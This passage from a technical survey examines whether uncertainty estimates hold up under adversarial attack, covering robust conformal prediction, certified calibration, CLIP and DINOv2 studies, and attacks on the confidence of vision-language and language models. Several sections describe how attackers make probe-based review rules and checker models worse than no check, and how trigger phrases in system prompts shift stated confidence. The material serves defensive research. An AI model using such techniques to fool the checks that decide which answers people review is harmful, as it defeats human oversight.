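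This is why, when Yan and colleagues tested the corrected method with the original scores, it put all 10 labels in every CIFAR-10 set and all 1,000 in every ImageNet set. Such sets are useless, even though they always contain the right answer. The researchers therefore transformed the scores to spread them out near the threshold, so that raising it would let in fewer extra labels. This reduced the average CIFAR-10 set to 2.3 labels at ε = 0.125. On ImageNet, where they also used a tighter error limit, the average was 59 labels at ε = 0.25. Using 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256 reduced the CIFAR-10 average to 1.8 but took 16 times the computation.

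### Bounding the score by analysing the network

Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, replaced noise with formal verification. A verifier computes, layer by layer, bounds on each output over all inputs within the budget. One version of their method runs the verifier on each new image. It computes the lowest score each label could have had before an attack and keeps the label if that score is under the ordinary threshold. The clean image lies within the budget of the attacked one, so the true label's lowest score cannot exceed its clean score. The other version computes the highest score each calibration image could reach and derives a higher threshold from those scores. It does not need to verify new images, but it must be recalibrated if the budget changes.

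Verification works for per-pixel budgets as well as ℓ2 budgets, and for models that predict a number. In a simulated game where the model predicted a range for the players' total reward, attacks reduced ordinary conformal coverage to 74.5 per cent, against a target of 90 per cent. The verified ranges had 98.5 per cent coverage but were about 75 per cent wider.

The main obstacle is scale, because for large networks exact verification takes too long and approximate verification gives limits too wide to be useful. Jeary and colleagues tested images from up to 200 classes but not ImageNet. They used ordinary networks and noted that adversarial training would tighten the limits. The two methods can therefore be combined, with adversarial training making the model more stable and verification proving how stable it is.

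### Cheaper guarantees

Work since 2024 has mainly reduced the computation. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) introduced CAS, which obtains smaller sets by using the whole distribution of noisy scores instead of only their average. CAS still needed thousands of noisy copies to work well. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) recorded only whether each noisy score passes a threshold. Limits on a yes-or-no outcome are tighter, and about 150 copies were enough on CIFAR-10.

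Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduced this to one. Their method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the new image, then applies ordinary conformal prediction. Smoothing limits how fast the probability of covering the right label can fall as the image moves. If coverage is 1 − α without an attack, it is at least

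Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − ε/σ)

under attack. To guarantee 90 per cent with ε/σ = 0.5, the user calibrates for 96.3 per cent. The sets were about as large as those of the earlier method with roughly 100 copies. Processing 5,000 ImageNet images through a large vision transformer took under 3 minutes, compared with almost 6 hours. The disadvantage is that the set for a given image varies more from one run to the next. The noise must also be new each time, because an attacker who knows it can break the guarantee.

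*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) avoids adding noise by building networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs. The score can then change by at most the attack budget times a known constant, and the prediction sets take only slightly longer to compute than ordinary ones. The method needs a specially built network, so it cannot be used with most existing models.

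The table compares average set sizes for a target coverage of 90 per cent. Jeary and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 tests. Yan and colleagues reported the first ImageNet result, and Massena and colleagues reported the other two.

| Method | ℓ2 budget | Coverage | Average set size | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10 (10 labels)** | | | | |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 0.03 | 87.8% | 1.7 | one pass |
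| Corrected smoothing | 0.03 | 100% | 10 | 1,024 passes |
| Corrected smoothing, transformed scores | 0.03 | 98.3% | 8.4 | 1,024 passes |
| Verification of each new image | 0.03 | 98.6% | 4.5 | about 0.5 s |
| Verification at calibration | 0.03 | 99.5% | 5.0 | one pass |
| **ImageNet (1,000 labels)** | | | | |
| Corrected smoothing, transformed scores, tighter error limit | 0.25 | at least 90%, by proof | 59 | 256 passes |
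| CAS | 0.02 | 100% | 1,000 | 7.9 s |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | 0.02 | 97.4% | 111 | 0.012 s |

Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on the network. Transformed scores gave sets of 8.4 labels in Jeary and colleagues' test but 2.3 in Yan and colleagues' own test, even though the second test used a budget four times as large. The ratio ε/σ was 0.5 in both. The most likely reason for the difference is that Yan and colleagues used networks trained on noisy images and Jeary and colleagues did not. CAS may also look worse than it should, because it ran with 1,024 noisy copies, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that its sets grow sharply with fewer than about 2,000.

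All the budgets in the table are far smaller than those in the RobustBench experiments. Changing each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 1.74, 58 times the CIFAR-10 budget in the table. On ImageNet, a change of 4/255 per value has a size of about 6.1, 24 times the largest ImageNet budget. No method in the table offers a guarantee against the attacks that Ledda and colleagues used to measure uncertainty spans.

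Some of the proofs have also had flaws. Besides the gap that Yan and colleagues closed, Massena and colleagues found an error in another of Gendler and colleagues' results, a lower limit on the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction under attack. The paper on CAS had repeated the error.

### Is a large set useful?

A set of 59 ImageNet labels rules out 94 per cent of the possibilities. This could help someone identifying a plant, particularly if the remaining labels are similar species. It doesn't help software that must choose one action. For the hospital, even a set of two labels requires a review, so larger sets mean more work for radiologists.

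The average set size can also be misleading. The paper on RCP1 gives the example of a method that returns one label for half the images and all 1,000 for the rest. Its sets average about 500 labels, yet it is more useful than a method that always returns 100. The share of small sets is therefore a better measure for a system that passes difficult cases to a person.

However, the guarantee does not apply to the small sets separately. Suppose coverage is 90 per cent and one scan in five gets a single label. All the errors could fall on those scans, and half of the labels that the hospital accepts without review would then be wrong. In the RCP1 experiments, small sets contained the right label more than 90 per cent of the time, but the proof does not cover this result. A hospital that relies on single-label sets would also have to measure their selective risk.

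Massena and colleagues also showed that users who need small sets can keep the ordinary ones and calculate how far their coverage could fall. The calculation uses separate labelled images and gives limits for every attack budget at once, with a chosen level of confidence. The hospital would then know, for example, that coverage could not fall below 70 per cent at a certain budget, and could decide whether that was acceptable. As with their robust sets, the limits are informative only if the network is already stable.

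### Certified calibration

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) studied guarantees for confidence values in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*. They asked how badly calibrated a group of predictions could become if an attacker perturbed every image within an ℓ2 budget. Their method starts from a smoothed classifier and includes only images for which the classifier can guarantee that the label won't change. For each of these images, the classifier also guarantees that the confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

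One of their measures is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The worst case is a perfect maximum miscalibration attack, with confidence at l for every right answer and at u for every wrong one:

worst Brier score = (1/N) · [Σ (1 − l)² over right answers + Σ u² over wrong answers]

Suppose a model labels eight scans correctly with a confidence of 0.9 and two wrongly with a confidence of 0.6. Its Brier score is 0.08. If an attacker can move each confidence by 0.15, all ten end up at 0.75 and the score doubles to 0.16.

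The same attack would reduce the ECE from 0.20 to 0.05, because the model is right on 80 per cent of the scans and now has a confidence of 0.75 on all of them. A different attack therefore produces the worst ECE, and it is harder to find because a small change in confidence can move an image into another bucket. Emde and colleagues search for it with a numerical optimiser, which may miss the true maximum, so their figure for the ECE is only an approximation. Their limit on the Brier score is exact for the given l and u.

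The table shows the approximate worst-case ECE of the best CIFAR-10 models. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model provably labels correctly under attack. Calibration training means further training on perturbations that damage calibration.

| ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, adversarial training | Worst-case ECE, with calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.101 |
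| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.272 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.422 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

The result is informative at a budget of 0.05, but at 0.5 a user learns only that confidence and accuracy might differ by almost 50 percentage points, which doesn't help much in setting a review threshold. Calibration training improves results at the larger budgets, but on ImageNet it changed them by only 1 to 2 per cent.

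Direct attacks in the same paper did much less damage to adversarially trained models than to ordinary ones. A perturbation of 2/255 per pixel value that kept every label raised calibration error from 0.037 to 0.472 in an undefended ImageNet network, but only from 0.090 to 0.116 in an adversarially trained one. The actual worst case for a robust model may therefore be far better than anyone can currently prove.

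### Carrying a guarantee to a new setting

Unlike a test result, a proof holds in any setting that meets its conditions. For robust conformal prediction, these conditions concern the perturbations, the score and the calibration data.

The defender must be able to describe the set of possible perturbations in advance. Pixel budgets do this for images, although a sticker on a road sign may change a few pixels by far more than any budget above. For text, the budget could be a number of inserted or deleted words. The defender then has to work out which original texts could have produced the one received. If an attacker may have inserted up to two words into a prompt that now has 100, there are only about 5,000 possible originals, and the defender could check them all. If the attacker may instead have deleted one word, and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, there are about five million. No budget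 of this kind covers an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt.

The defender must also be able to limit how far the score can move. Smoothing needs only the model's outputs, so in principle it would work for a language model's probabilities, or even for a confidence the model states in words. But the model must still answer well when the input is noisy, and random changes to words can alter a sentence's meaning. Lipschitz bounds are harder to transfer because, as Massena and colleagues note, networks based on attention, which include nearly all current language models, do not have the required property.

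Finally, the calibration data must represent the clean inputs the system will receive. A guarantee based on one hospital's scans does not carry over to a hospital with different scanners and patients. Even when the data match, the guarantee holds only on average across patients, so coverage for a small group could be much lower.

Conformal prediction has spread quickly to language models, but most of this work does not consider an attacker. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses it to detect false statements and adapts the threshold to each prompt. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists several such methods that rely on clean calibration data, and shows that social pressure on a language model can break the guarantee even when the question stays the same. The usual correction for changed data,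 which gives more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new ones, cannot help here because the inputs have not changed.

There appear to be few robust conformal methods for language and vision-language models. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to language models that grade answers, counts only a small number of robust conformal methods of any kind. One of the closest attempts is *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026). To check that an attack cannot change a label, it replaces a slow method with a fast one, and uses conformal methods to limit how often the fast one wrongly approves an input. On ImageNet, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14, the slow method approved 70 per cent of images and needed 1,950 passes for each. The fast one approved 56 per cent with a single pass, and its error rate was 2.3 per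 cent. The paper proposes the framework, which also covers inserted and deleted words, for language models, but it protects only the label, not the uncertainty estimate.

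## Do the uncertainty estimates of vision foundation models hold up under attack?

Vision foundation models are the new setting closest to the original experiments. Their inputs are still pixels, so the same attack budgets and search methods apply, but their confidence comes from a different source. Two models recur in this research, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images paired with captions and can sort images into classes it wasn't trained to recognise. Meta's DINOv2 learned from images alone and turns each image into features that other programs can use.

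### Where CLIP's confidence comes from

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector of length one, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training moved the vectors of matching images and captions together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify an image, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and CLIP compares the image vector v with each sentence vector t(k):

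p(k) = exp(v·t(k)/τ) / Σ exp(v·t(j)/τ), summing over all classes j

The product v·t(k) is the cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. The temperature τ is 0.01, so CLIP multiplies every similarity by 100 before applying softmax. If an image has similarities of 0.28 with "dog", 0.25 with "wolf" and 0.22 with "cat", the confidence in "dog" is 0.95. With a temperature of 0.07, it would be 0.48. The confidence also depends on the user's list of classes, and without "wolf" on the list it would be 0.998 at the original temperature of 0.01.

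### Wrong answers that look surer

Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, attacked CLIP on 16 image datasets with projected gradient descent, a Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, using a perturbation budget of 1/255. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 64 per cent to below 5 per cent under each attack. The entropy of its predictions also fell on most datasets, so its wrong predictions under attack were more confident than its predictions before the attack.

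None of these attacks aimed at the entropy. The likely explanation is that they kept lowering the probability of the right class after the label had changed. In the example, entropy first rises and then falls:

| Stage of the attack | Similarity: dog, wolf, cat | Top label and confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.28, 0.25, 0.22 | dog, 0.95 | 0.21 |
| At the boundary | 0.265, 0.265, 0.22 | tie, 0.50 | 0.72 |
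| After | 0.24, 0.30, 0.22 | wolf, 0.997 | 0.02 |

Because of the low temperature, changes of 0.04 and 0.05 in similarity are enough to carry the image well past the boundary.

This could be a problem for defences that use entropy while the model is running. Test-time prompt tuning makes several altered copies of an image and adjusts CLIP's text prompts using the copies with the lowest entropy. If an attack makes wrong answers look certain, those may be the wrong copies to trust. *R-TPT* (2025) tries to resist attacks by minimising the entropy of each copy separately and weighting the copies by their reliability. Minimising entropy also lowers the score that a rule would use to flag predictions for review, so such a defence might correct the label without making the uncertainty estimate trustworthy. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) instead perturbs the image again to push it away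 from its current vector, which should undo the "false stability" of attacked images.

### Training on the evidence as well as the label

Lu and colleagues' defence, UCAT, fine-tunes CLIP's image network on attacked images and leaves the text network unchanged. It treats each similarity as evidence for a class, in the manner of evidential learning:

α(k) = exp((v·t(k) + 1)/τ′), with τ′ = 0.07

These values define a Dirichlet distribution. Their proportions across the classes determine the aleatoric uncertainty, and their total determines the epistemic uncertainty. Softmax probabilities don't depend on the total. If an attack lowered all three similarities in the example by 0.07, the probabilities would stay the same, but each α would shrink by a factor of 2.7.

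The training loss has two terms:

L = −ln p(y | attacked image) + λ · KL(Dir(α attacked) ‖ Dir(α clean))

The first term is the usual adversarial training loss. The second penalises any difference between the evidence for the attacked image and for the clean one, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With the first term alone, the method is identical to the earlier TeCoA, so comparing the two methods shows the effect of the second term. The table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets after fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

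| Model | Clean, trained at 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | Clean, trained at 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 43.8% | 28.7% | 36.7% | 19.5% |
| UCAT | 54.2% | 30.6% | 45.2% | 20.7% |

UCAT's main benefit is a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images. Matching the softmax probabilities but not the total evidence raised TeCoA's clean accuracy at 1/255 only to 45.1 per cent. Swapping the two distributions in the KL term gave a clean accuracy of 36.7 per cent, worse than with no second term.

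UCAT did poorly on two specialised datasets, one of satellite images and one of microscope images of tissue. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, it labelled 30 per cent of the tissue images correctly, compared with 47 per cent for TeCoA. Without an attack, the original CLIP labelled only 52 per cent correctly, barely better than guessing between two classes. Lu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's knowledge of such images is too weak to be worth preserving.

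Lu and colleagues chart the average uncertainty results under AutoAttack at 2/255. UCAT had a lower ECE than the other fine-tuned models, and both its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is evidence that fine-tuning can repair the false certainty caused by attacks on the label. The results may overstate the benefit, though, because AutoAttack normally leaves the confidence of most right answers unchanged.

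In the example, the three α values add up to about 180 million, so the formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of practically zero. To get usable values, Lu and colleagues replace the exponential with softplus, which grows much more slowly. They argue that this changes the size of the estimates but not their order. That holds for each class separately but not necessarily for the total across classes. For example, inputs of 10 and 0 give more total evidence than 9 and 9 under the exponential, but less under softplus.

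All these results are for very small perturbations. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) tested earlier fine-tuned versions of CLIP at 4/255. The models correctly labelled at most 5 per cent of flower photographs and under 1 per cent of car and aircraft photographs. The ImageNet classifiers in the RobustBench study kept 25 to 60 per cent accuracy at 4/255, though they had trained on the classes in the test.

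### Does under-confidence return?

The RobustBench classifiers were mostly under-confident on clean images, and there are signs of the same effect in CLIP. Lu and colleagues report that their fine-tuned model is less certain about clean images than the original. They regard this as an improvement, but the images have not become harder. Some extra uncertainty is justified, since average clean accuracy fell by ten percentage points. We would need the model's signed calibration error on clean images to tell whether it became under-confident. An ECE measured under attack is not a substitute, because a model that labels 20 per cent of attacked images correctly has a low ECE if its average confidence is about 20 per cent, even if its confidence is just as low on clean images.

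Fine-tuning can also harm calibration when the training includes no attacks. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) tracked CLIP during ordinary fine-tuning. At first, the model learned the new task and kept its useful confidence values. Later, its outputs moved further from those of the original CLIP and its ECE rose, while its accuracy on unseen classes changed only gradually. The model could become over-confident or under-confident, and over-confidence was more severe in the example shown. A fair test of adversarial fine-tuning would therefore compare it with both the original CLIP and ordinary fine-tuning on the same images.

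### A detector whose entropy rises

An experiment with DINOv2 had the opposite result from the CLIP study. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) attacked AnomalyDINO, which looks for defects in photographs of industrial products. AnomalyDINO stores DINOv2's features for small patches of one to 16 normal photographs. It then measures the distance from each patch of a new photograph to the most similar stored patch, and averages the largest 1 per cent of these distances to get an anomaly score.

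The score is not a probability, so Khan and Krawczyk converted it with Platt scaling:

p(defect) = 1/(1 + exp(−(A·score + B)))

They chose A and B using a fifth of the test images, then attacked the photographs with a single gradient step at 8/255. The table shows results for detectors with one stored photograph. Entropy here can be at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

| Dataset | AUROC, clean → attacked | Entropy without Platt scaling | Entropy with Platt scaling |
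|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 0.965 → 0.611 | 0.614 → 0.661 | 0.122 → 0.490 |
| VisA | 0.857 → 0.528 | 0.530 → 0.660 | 0.414 → 0.659 |

Khan and Krawczyk suggest using high entropy to flag attacked images. Their result differs from the CLIP result probably because the attacks moved the predictions by different amounts. Suppose a normal product has a defect probability of 0.05 and a faulty one 0.95, each with an entropy of 0.20. A weak attack might move these probabilities to 0.36 and 0.64, raising both entropies to 0.65. A stronger attack could swap the original probabilities, which would make both answers wrong and return both entropies to 0.20. The attack on AnomalyDINO left its AUROC slightly above 0.5, the level of guessing, which suggests that most scores ended up near the middle. The attacks on CLIP took up to 100 steps and continued well past the decision boundary.

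The attack on AnomalyDINO was also indirect. Khan and Krawczyk trained a simple substitute classifier on DINOv2's features and used its gradient to try to change its labels. The attack did not target the entropy or the anomaly score. The proposed flag thus has the same weakness as the dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner broke, and Khan and Krawczyk leave stronger, adaptive attacks to future work. Platt scaling does not make the detector more robust, because it keeps the scores in the same order. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026), a later study of such detectors, adds that calibrated probabilities alone don't guarantee that an alarm will keep its intended false-alarm rate when conditions change.

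Researchers have also used uncertainty to detect attacks on large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes two scores from the features just before the model's output, one for conflicting evidence and one for missing evidence. The scores detected adversarial images, invented objects and other failures better than existing methods. But the adversarial images were designed to change the model's answer, so the result does not show whether the scores would still work if an attacker targeted them.

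### One backbone, many tasks

Many applications use the same foundation model as a backbone and add a small task-specific network, or head, on top. An ordinary attack targets one head. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, target the backbone f instead:

maximise the distance between f(x + δ) and f(x), with the change to the image within the budget

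A task-agnostic attacker doesn't need to know what the model's heads do. In one example with DINOv2, an attack on segmentation damaged the outline of a horse, but the classifier still labelled the image "horse". The task-agnostic attack disrupted both segmentation and classification. Pulfer and colleagues studied 18 backbones and measured the damage to task performance, not to any uncertainty estimate.

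The effect on uncertainty is hard to predict, because features far from the original could make one head confident and another uncertain. An attacker who wanted a particular effect could choose a target for the features. For example, moving an unfamiliar image's features close to those of a familiar one could lower every head's uncertainty at once. Pulfer and colleagues describe targeted attacks but test only untargeted ones. They also cite an earlier under-confidence attack that makes ordinary images look out-of-distribution to the backbone, so that every application that shares the backbone rejects them.

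Defending a shared backbone could also protect the models built on it. *Robust CLIP* (2024) placed adversarially fine-tuned CLIP image networks inside large vision-language models. Attacks meant to force a chosen output, such as "Sell your stocks", succeeded every time against the ordinary model but failed against all the robust versions. The defence can therefore protect a larger model's answers, but this result is not evidence about the model's confidence.

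### When confidence is the target

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, directly attacked the confidence of four vision-language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions about images. For each model and question set, they chose 1,000 questions, half of which the model answered correctly. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 but had to keep the answer the same, character for character. As in Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, the attacker lowered confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones.

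They tested seven confidence scores. One was the probability of the words in the answer, and others came from probes, small classifiers that predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. They measured each score by its AUROC, here the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Across the 12 combinations of model and question set, the median AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack and at most 0.09 after it. After the attack, 83 of the 84 individual results were worse than guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5, and the other was 0.52.

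An attacker can undermine uncertainty estimates without knowing which answers are right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attack that lowered confidence wherever it was high and raised it wherever it was low. It reduced AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two scores they could test fairly.

They then simulated a review rule based on the probes, with a threshold that let through 10 per cent of wrong answers before the attack. Under attack, the rule accepted up to 85 per cent of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one case, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74 to 18 per cent, below the 50 per cent that accepting every answer would have given. In all 12 combinations, an attack aimed at the rule made it worse than having no rule, after adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong.

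Stabilising the model's output probabilities may not be enough to protect such probes. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues allowed only small changes in the probabilities of all possible next words (a KL divergence of at most 0.2), their attack still did 62 per cent of its damage to one probe on average, and 36 per cent with a limit of 0.05. A model with a narrow entropy span could therefore still have an internal confidence score that an attacker can reverse.

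The attack requires full knowledge of the model and a separate search for each image, and its perturbations transfer poorly to other models. Re-saving the image as a medium-quality JPEG removed between a quarter and two thirds of the attacker's range. When answers were roughly 80 to 100 words or word fragments long, and so much harder to keep unchanged, the probes still did better than guessing on two of the four models.

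Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack methods that ask the model the same question several times. One such method, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that this entropy can be too low for ambiguous images even without an attacker, because an over-confident image representation makes the answers too similar. Their proposed fix, altering the image slightly for each sample while keeping the question fixed, improved the estimates on ordinary images, but an attacker might be able to make the answers for the altered copies agree.

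### Adversarial training of the confidence score

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried to defend the confidence score with adversarial training. They left the vision-language model unchanged and trained new probes on its internal activity, with a penalty if the attack changed a probe's score. They varied the strength of the penalty and attacked each new probe. To count as a success, a probe had to have an AUROC above 0.55 under attack and be more informative on clean images than the wording of the answer alone.

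No probe met both conditions. For one model and question set, the probe with the lightest penalty had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. The penalty that worked best under attack raised the AUROC there to 0.385 but lowered it on clean images to 0.629. The probe that came closest, on another model, reached 0.755 on clean images and 0.536 under attack. A probe cannot change the features it receives, so it can become more stable only by ignoring the features an attacker can alter, which turned out to be the informative ones.

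A separate model that checks the answers did not hold up under attack either. Its average AUROC was 0.66 before any attack and 0.57 when the attacker knew only the answering model. It fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query the checker's scores, and to 0.29 when the attacker had full knowledge of the checker.

These failures do not refute the idea that adversarial training protects uncertainty, because adversarial training in the original experiments changed the whole network, including the features. Fine-tuning the image network of a vision-language model, as *Robust CLIP* did, would be closer to those experiments. Khanmohammadi and colleagues left this out of their study, and the work on fine-tuned CLIP has tested uncertainty only under attacks aimed at the predicted label.

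## Can the stated or measured confidence of a language model be manipulated?

Attacks can manipulate a language model's confidence even when only text is involved, as in most uses. The attacks in the last section altered the picture that came with a question. Here the attacker has no pixels to adjust, and the answer is a string of words, not one of a fixed set of labels. However, most of the direct evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, and many of the attacks also change the answer.

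### Four measures of uncertainty

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.68. Products shrink as answers get longer, so a common measure averages the logarithms over the T tokens instead:

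(1/T) Σ ln p(token)

Here the average is −0.127, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.88 per token. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the main weakness of such measures is that a model can express one answer in many ways, so its token probabilities may be low only because it could have chosen other words.

A second approach asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many of the replies agree. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the replies by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups:

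SE = −Σ P(c) · ln P(c), summing over all groups c

For example, a user might ask a model ten times for the capital of Australia and get these replies:

| Reply | Number of times |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 4 |
| "It is Canberra" | 2 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 |
| "Sydney" | 3 |

The agreement is 0.7, because seven of the ten replies name Canberra. Counting each wording separately would give an entropy of 1.28. Grouping the three Canberra wordings together gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a semantic entropy of 0.61. The semantic entropy would be zero if all ten replies named the same city, even if that city were Sydney, which is the wrong answer. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which combines semantic entropy with token probabilities, notes that errors a model makes consistently and confidently are still hard to identify.

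The fourth measure is verbal confidence, a score that the model writes in its reply, such as "90%". It doesn't require access to probabilities or repeated questions, so it works with commercial models that return only text. But a good threshold is hard to set. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) chose thresholds meant to catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured the share they caught on new trivia questions. With Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and thresholds set on similar trivia questions, verbal confidence missed the target by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for semantic entropy. When the thresholds were set on maths problems, verbal confidence missed by 28 points and semantic entropy by 7. A review rule based on verbal confidence can therefore fail even when nobody is attacking the model.

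### A budget for words

For images, the budget ε limits how far each pixel value may move. Words have no such scale, so researchers limit the changes in other ways. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, allow an attacker to replace at most five words, each with a synonym. Other studies turn the original text X and the altered text X′ into vectors and require their similarity to exceed a threshold τ. The strictest limit concerns meaning. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, accept an altered question only if each version entails the other:

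X entails X′, and X′ entails X

These limits allow different changes. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" in "Is this dose safe for a child?" alters one word and may leave the vectors similar, but it reverses the question, so the entailment test should reject it. A complete rewording could pass the entailment test but would exceed a limit of five words. Sharma and colleagues use another language model to judge entailment. Running it on thousands of candidate texts would take too long, so some of their attacks use the similarity threshold during the search and apply the entailment test only at the end.

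Any limit on word changes is less dependable than ε, the limit on pixel changes. A pixel change of 8/255 almost never alters what a photograph shows, but deleting one word can change a question's meaning. If the model then gives a different answer or a lower confidence, it may be responding correctly to a different question.

Verbal confidence also changes in steps. An attacker can usually reach any entropy between the lowest and highest values for an image, but a model that states its confidence in multiples of ten has no value between 80 and 90 per cent, so its uncertainty span is a short list of values. Thresholds of 81 and 85 per cent would then give the same decisions, and a drop from 90 to 80 per cent would send the answer to review under either one.

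### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu describe their July 2025 paper, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, as the first comprehensive study of adversarial attacks on verbal confidence. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with smaller experiments on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. They sampled 200 questions from each of three collections: TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical exam questions) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer).

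The models stated their confidence in one of four ways. They gave an answer and a score directly, reasoned step by step first, rated each step as well as the final answer, or answered several times so that the researchers could average the scores. The attacks searched for small wording changes, such as synonyms and typos, that would lower the score.

Attacks that altered the question had a modest average effect. One that used synonyms lowered mean confidence by 5.8 percentage points, and one that replaced, swapped or removed words lowered it by 7.6. But the second attack affected only 42.5 per cent of the questions, and lowered confidence on those by an average of 17.6 points. A drop from 90 to 72 per cent could easily change whether someone trusts an answer. The table shows the second attack's results on the medical questions for three of the four ways of asking.

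| How the model states its confidence | Llama-3-8B, before → after | Right answers changed | GPT-3.5, before → after | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reasoning step by step | 89.1 → 81.4 | 86.3% | 96.6 → 94.8 | 24.0% |
| After rating each step | 58.1 → 44.3 | 46.8% | 63.6 → 52.9 | 43.2% |
| As an average over several replies | 87.9 → 76.5 | 83.0% | 97.0 → 94.9 | 34.1% |

Models that rated each step stated much lower confidence even before the attack, which usually lowered it further. A review rule based on a score that stays near 97 per cent hardly ever flags an error, but a score that varies more is easier for an attacker to manipulate.

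The maximum reduction of 30 per cent mentioned in the paper's introduction matches the effect of typos in StrategyQA questions when GPT-3.5 rated each step. Confidence fell by an average of 35.8 points on 84.5 per cent of the questions, or about 30 points averaged over all of them. The larger models were also vulnerable, with attacks lowering their mean confidence by 4.2 to 6.6 points.

An attacker can do more damage through the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every user's question. The attack that replaced, swapped or removed words lowered mean confidence by 11.2 points when applied to the system prompt and by about 5 points when applied to the question. Both figures cover only the same two ways of asking, direct and step by step. A company's system prompt is harder for an attacker to change than a question, but one change affects every user.

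Obadinma and Zhu also searched for short sequences of words that would lower confidence on many questions when appended to the system prompt. On average, these triggers lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by 10.3 points, with a worst case of 29.5, but GPT-3.5's by only 1.6. A version with more natural wording lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by an average of 3.4 points and GPT-3.5's by 6.7. Random words about confidence, used as a control, lowered it by less than a point on either model, so the triggers worked because of the search.

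### A score that barely reacts

In some of the same experiments, Obadinma and Zhu deleted the most important words of a question one after another. Average verbal confidence changed by less than 15 per cent even after most of the question had gone, while the answers changed far more consistently. A score that hardly changes when most of the question is missing cannot contain much information about whether the answer is right. As with image classifiers, a small uncertainty span is therefore not enough to make an estimate useful.

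Attacks that target only a model's answer can also make its stated confidence misleading. On a set of film reviews that earlier researchers had altered to fool language models, accuracy dropped but stated confidence fell by at most 5 per cent. The models therefore gave more wrong answers with nearly the same confidence, which affects a user who relies on the score much as an over-confidence attack would.

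### Lower confidence and different answers

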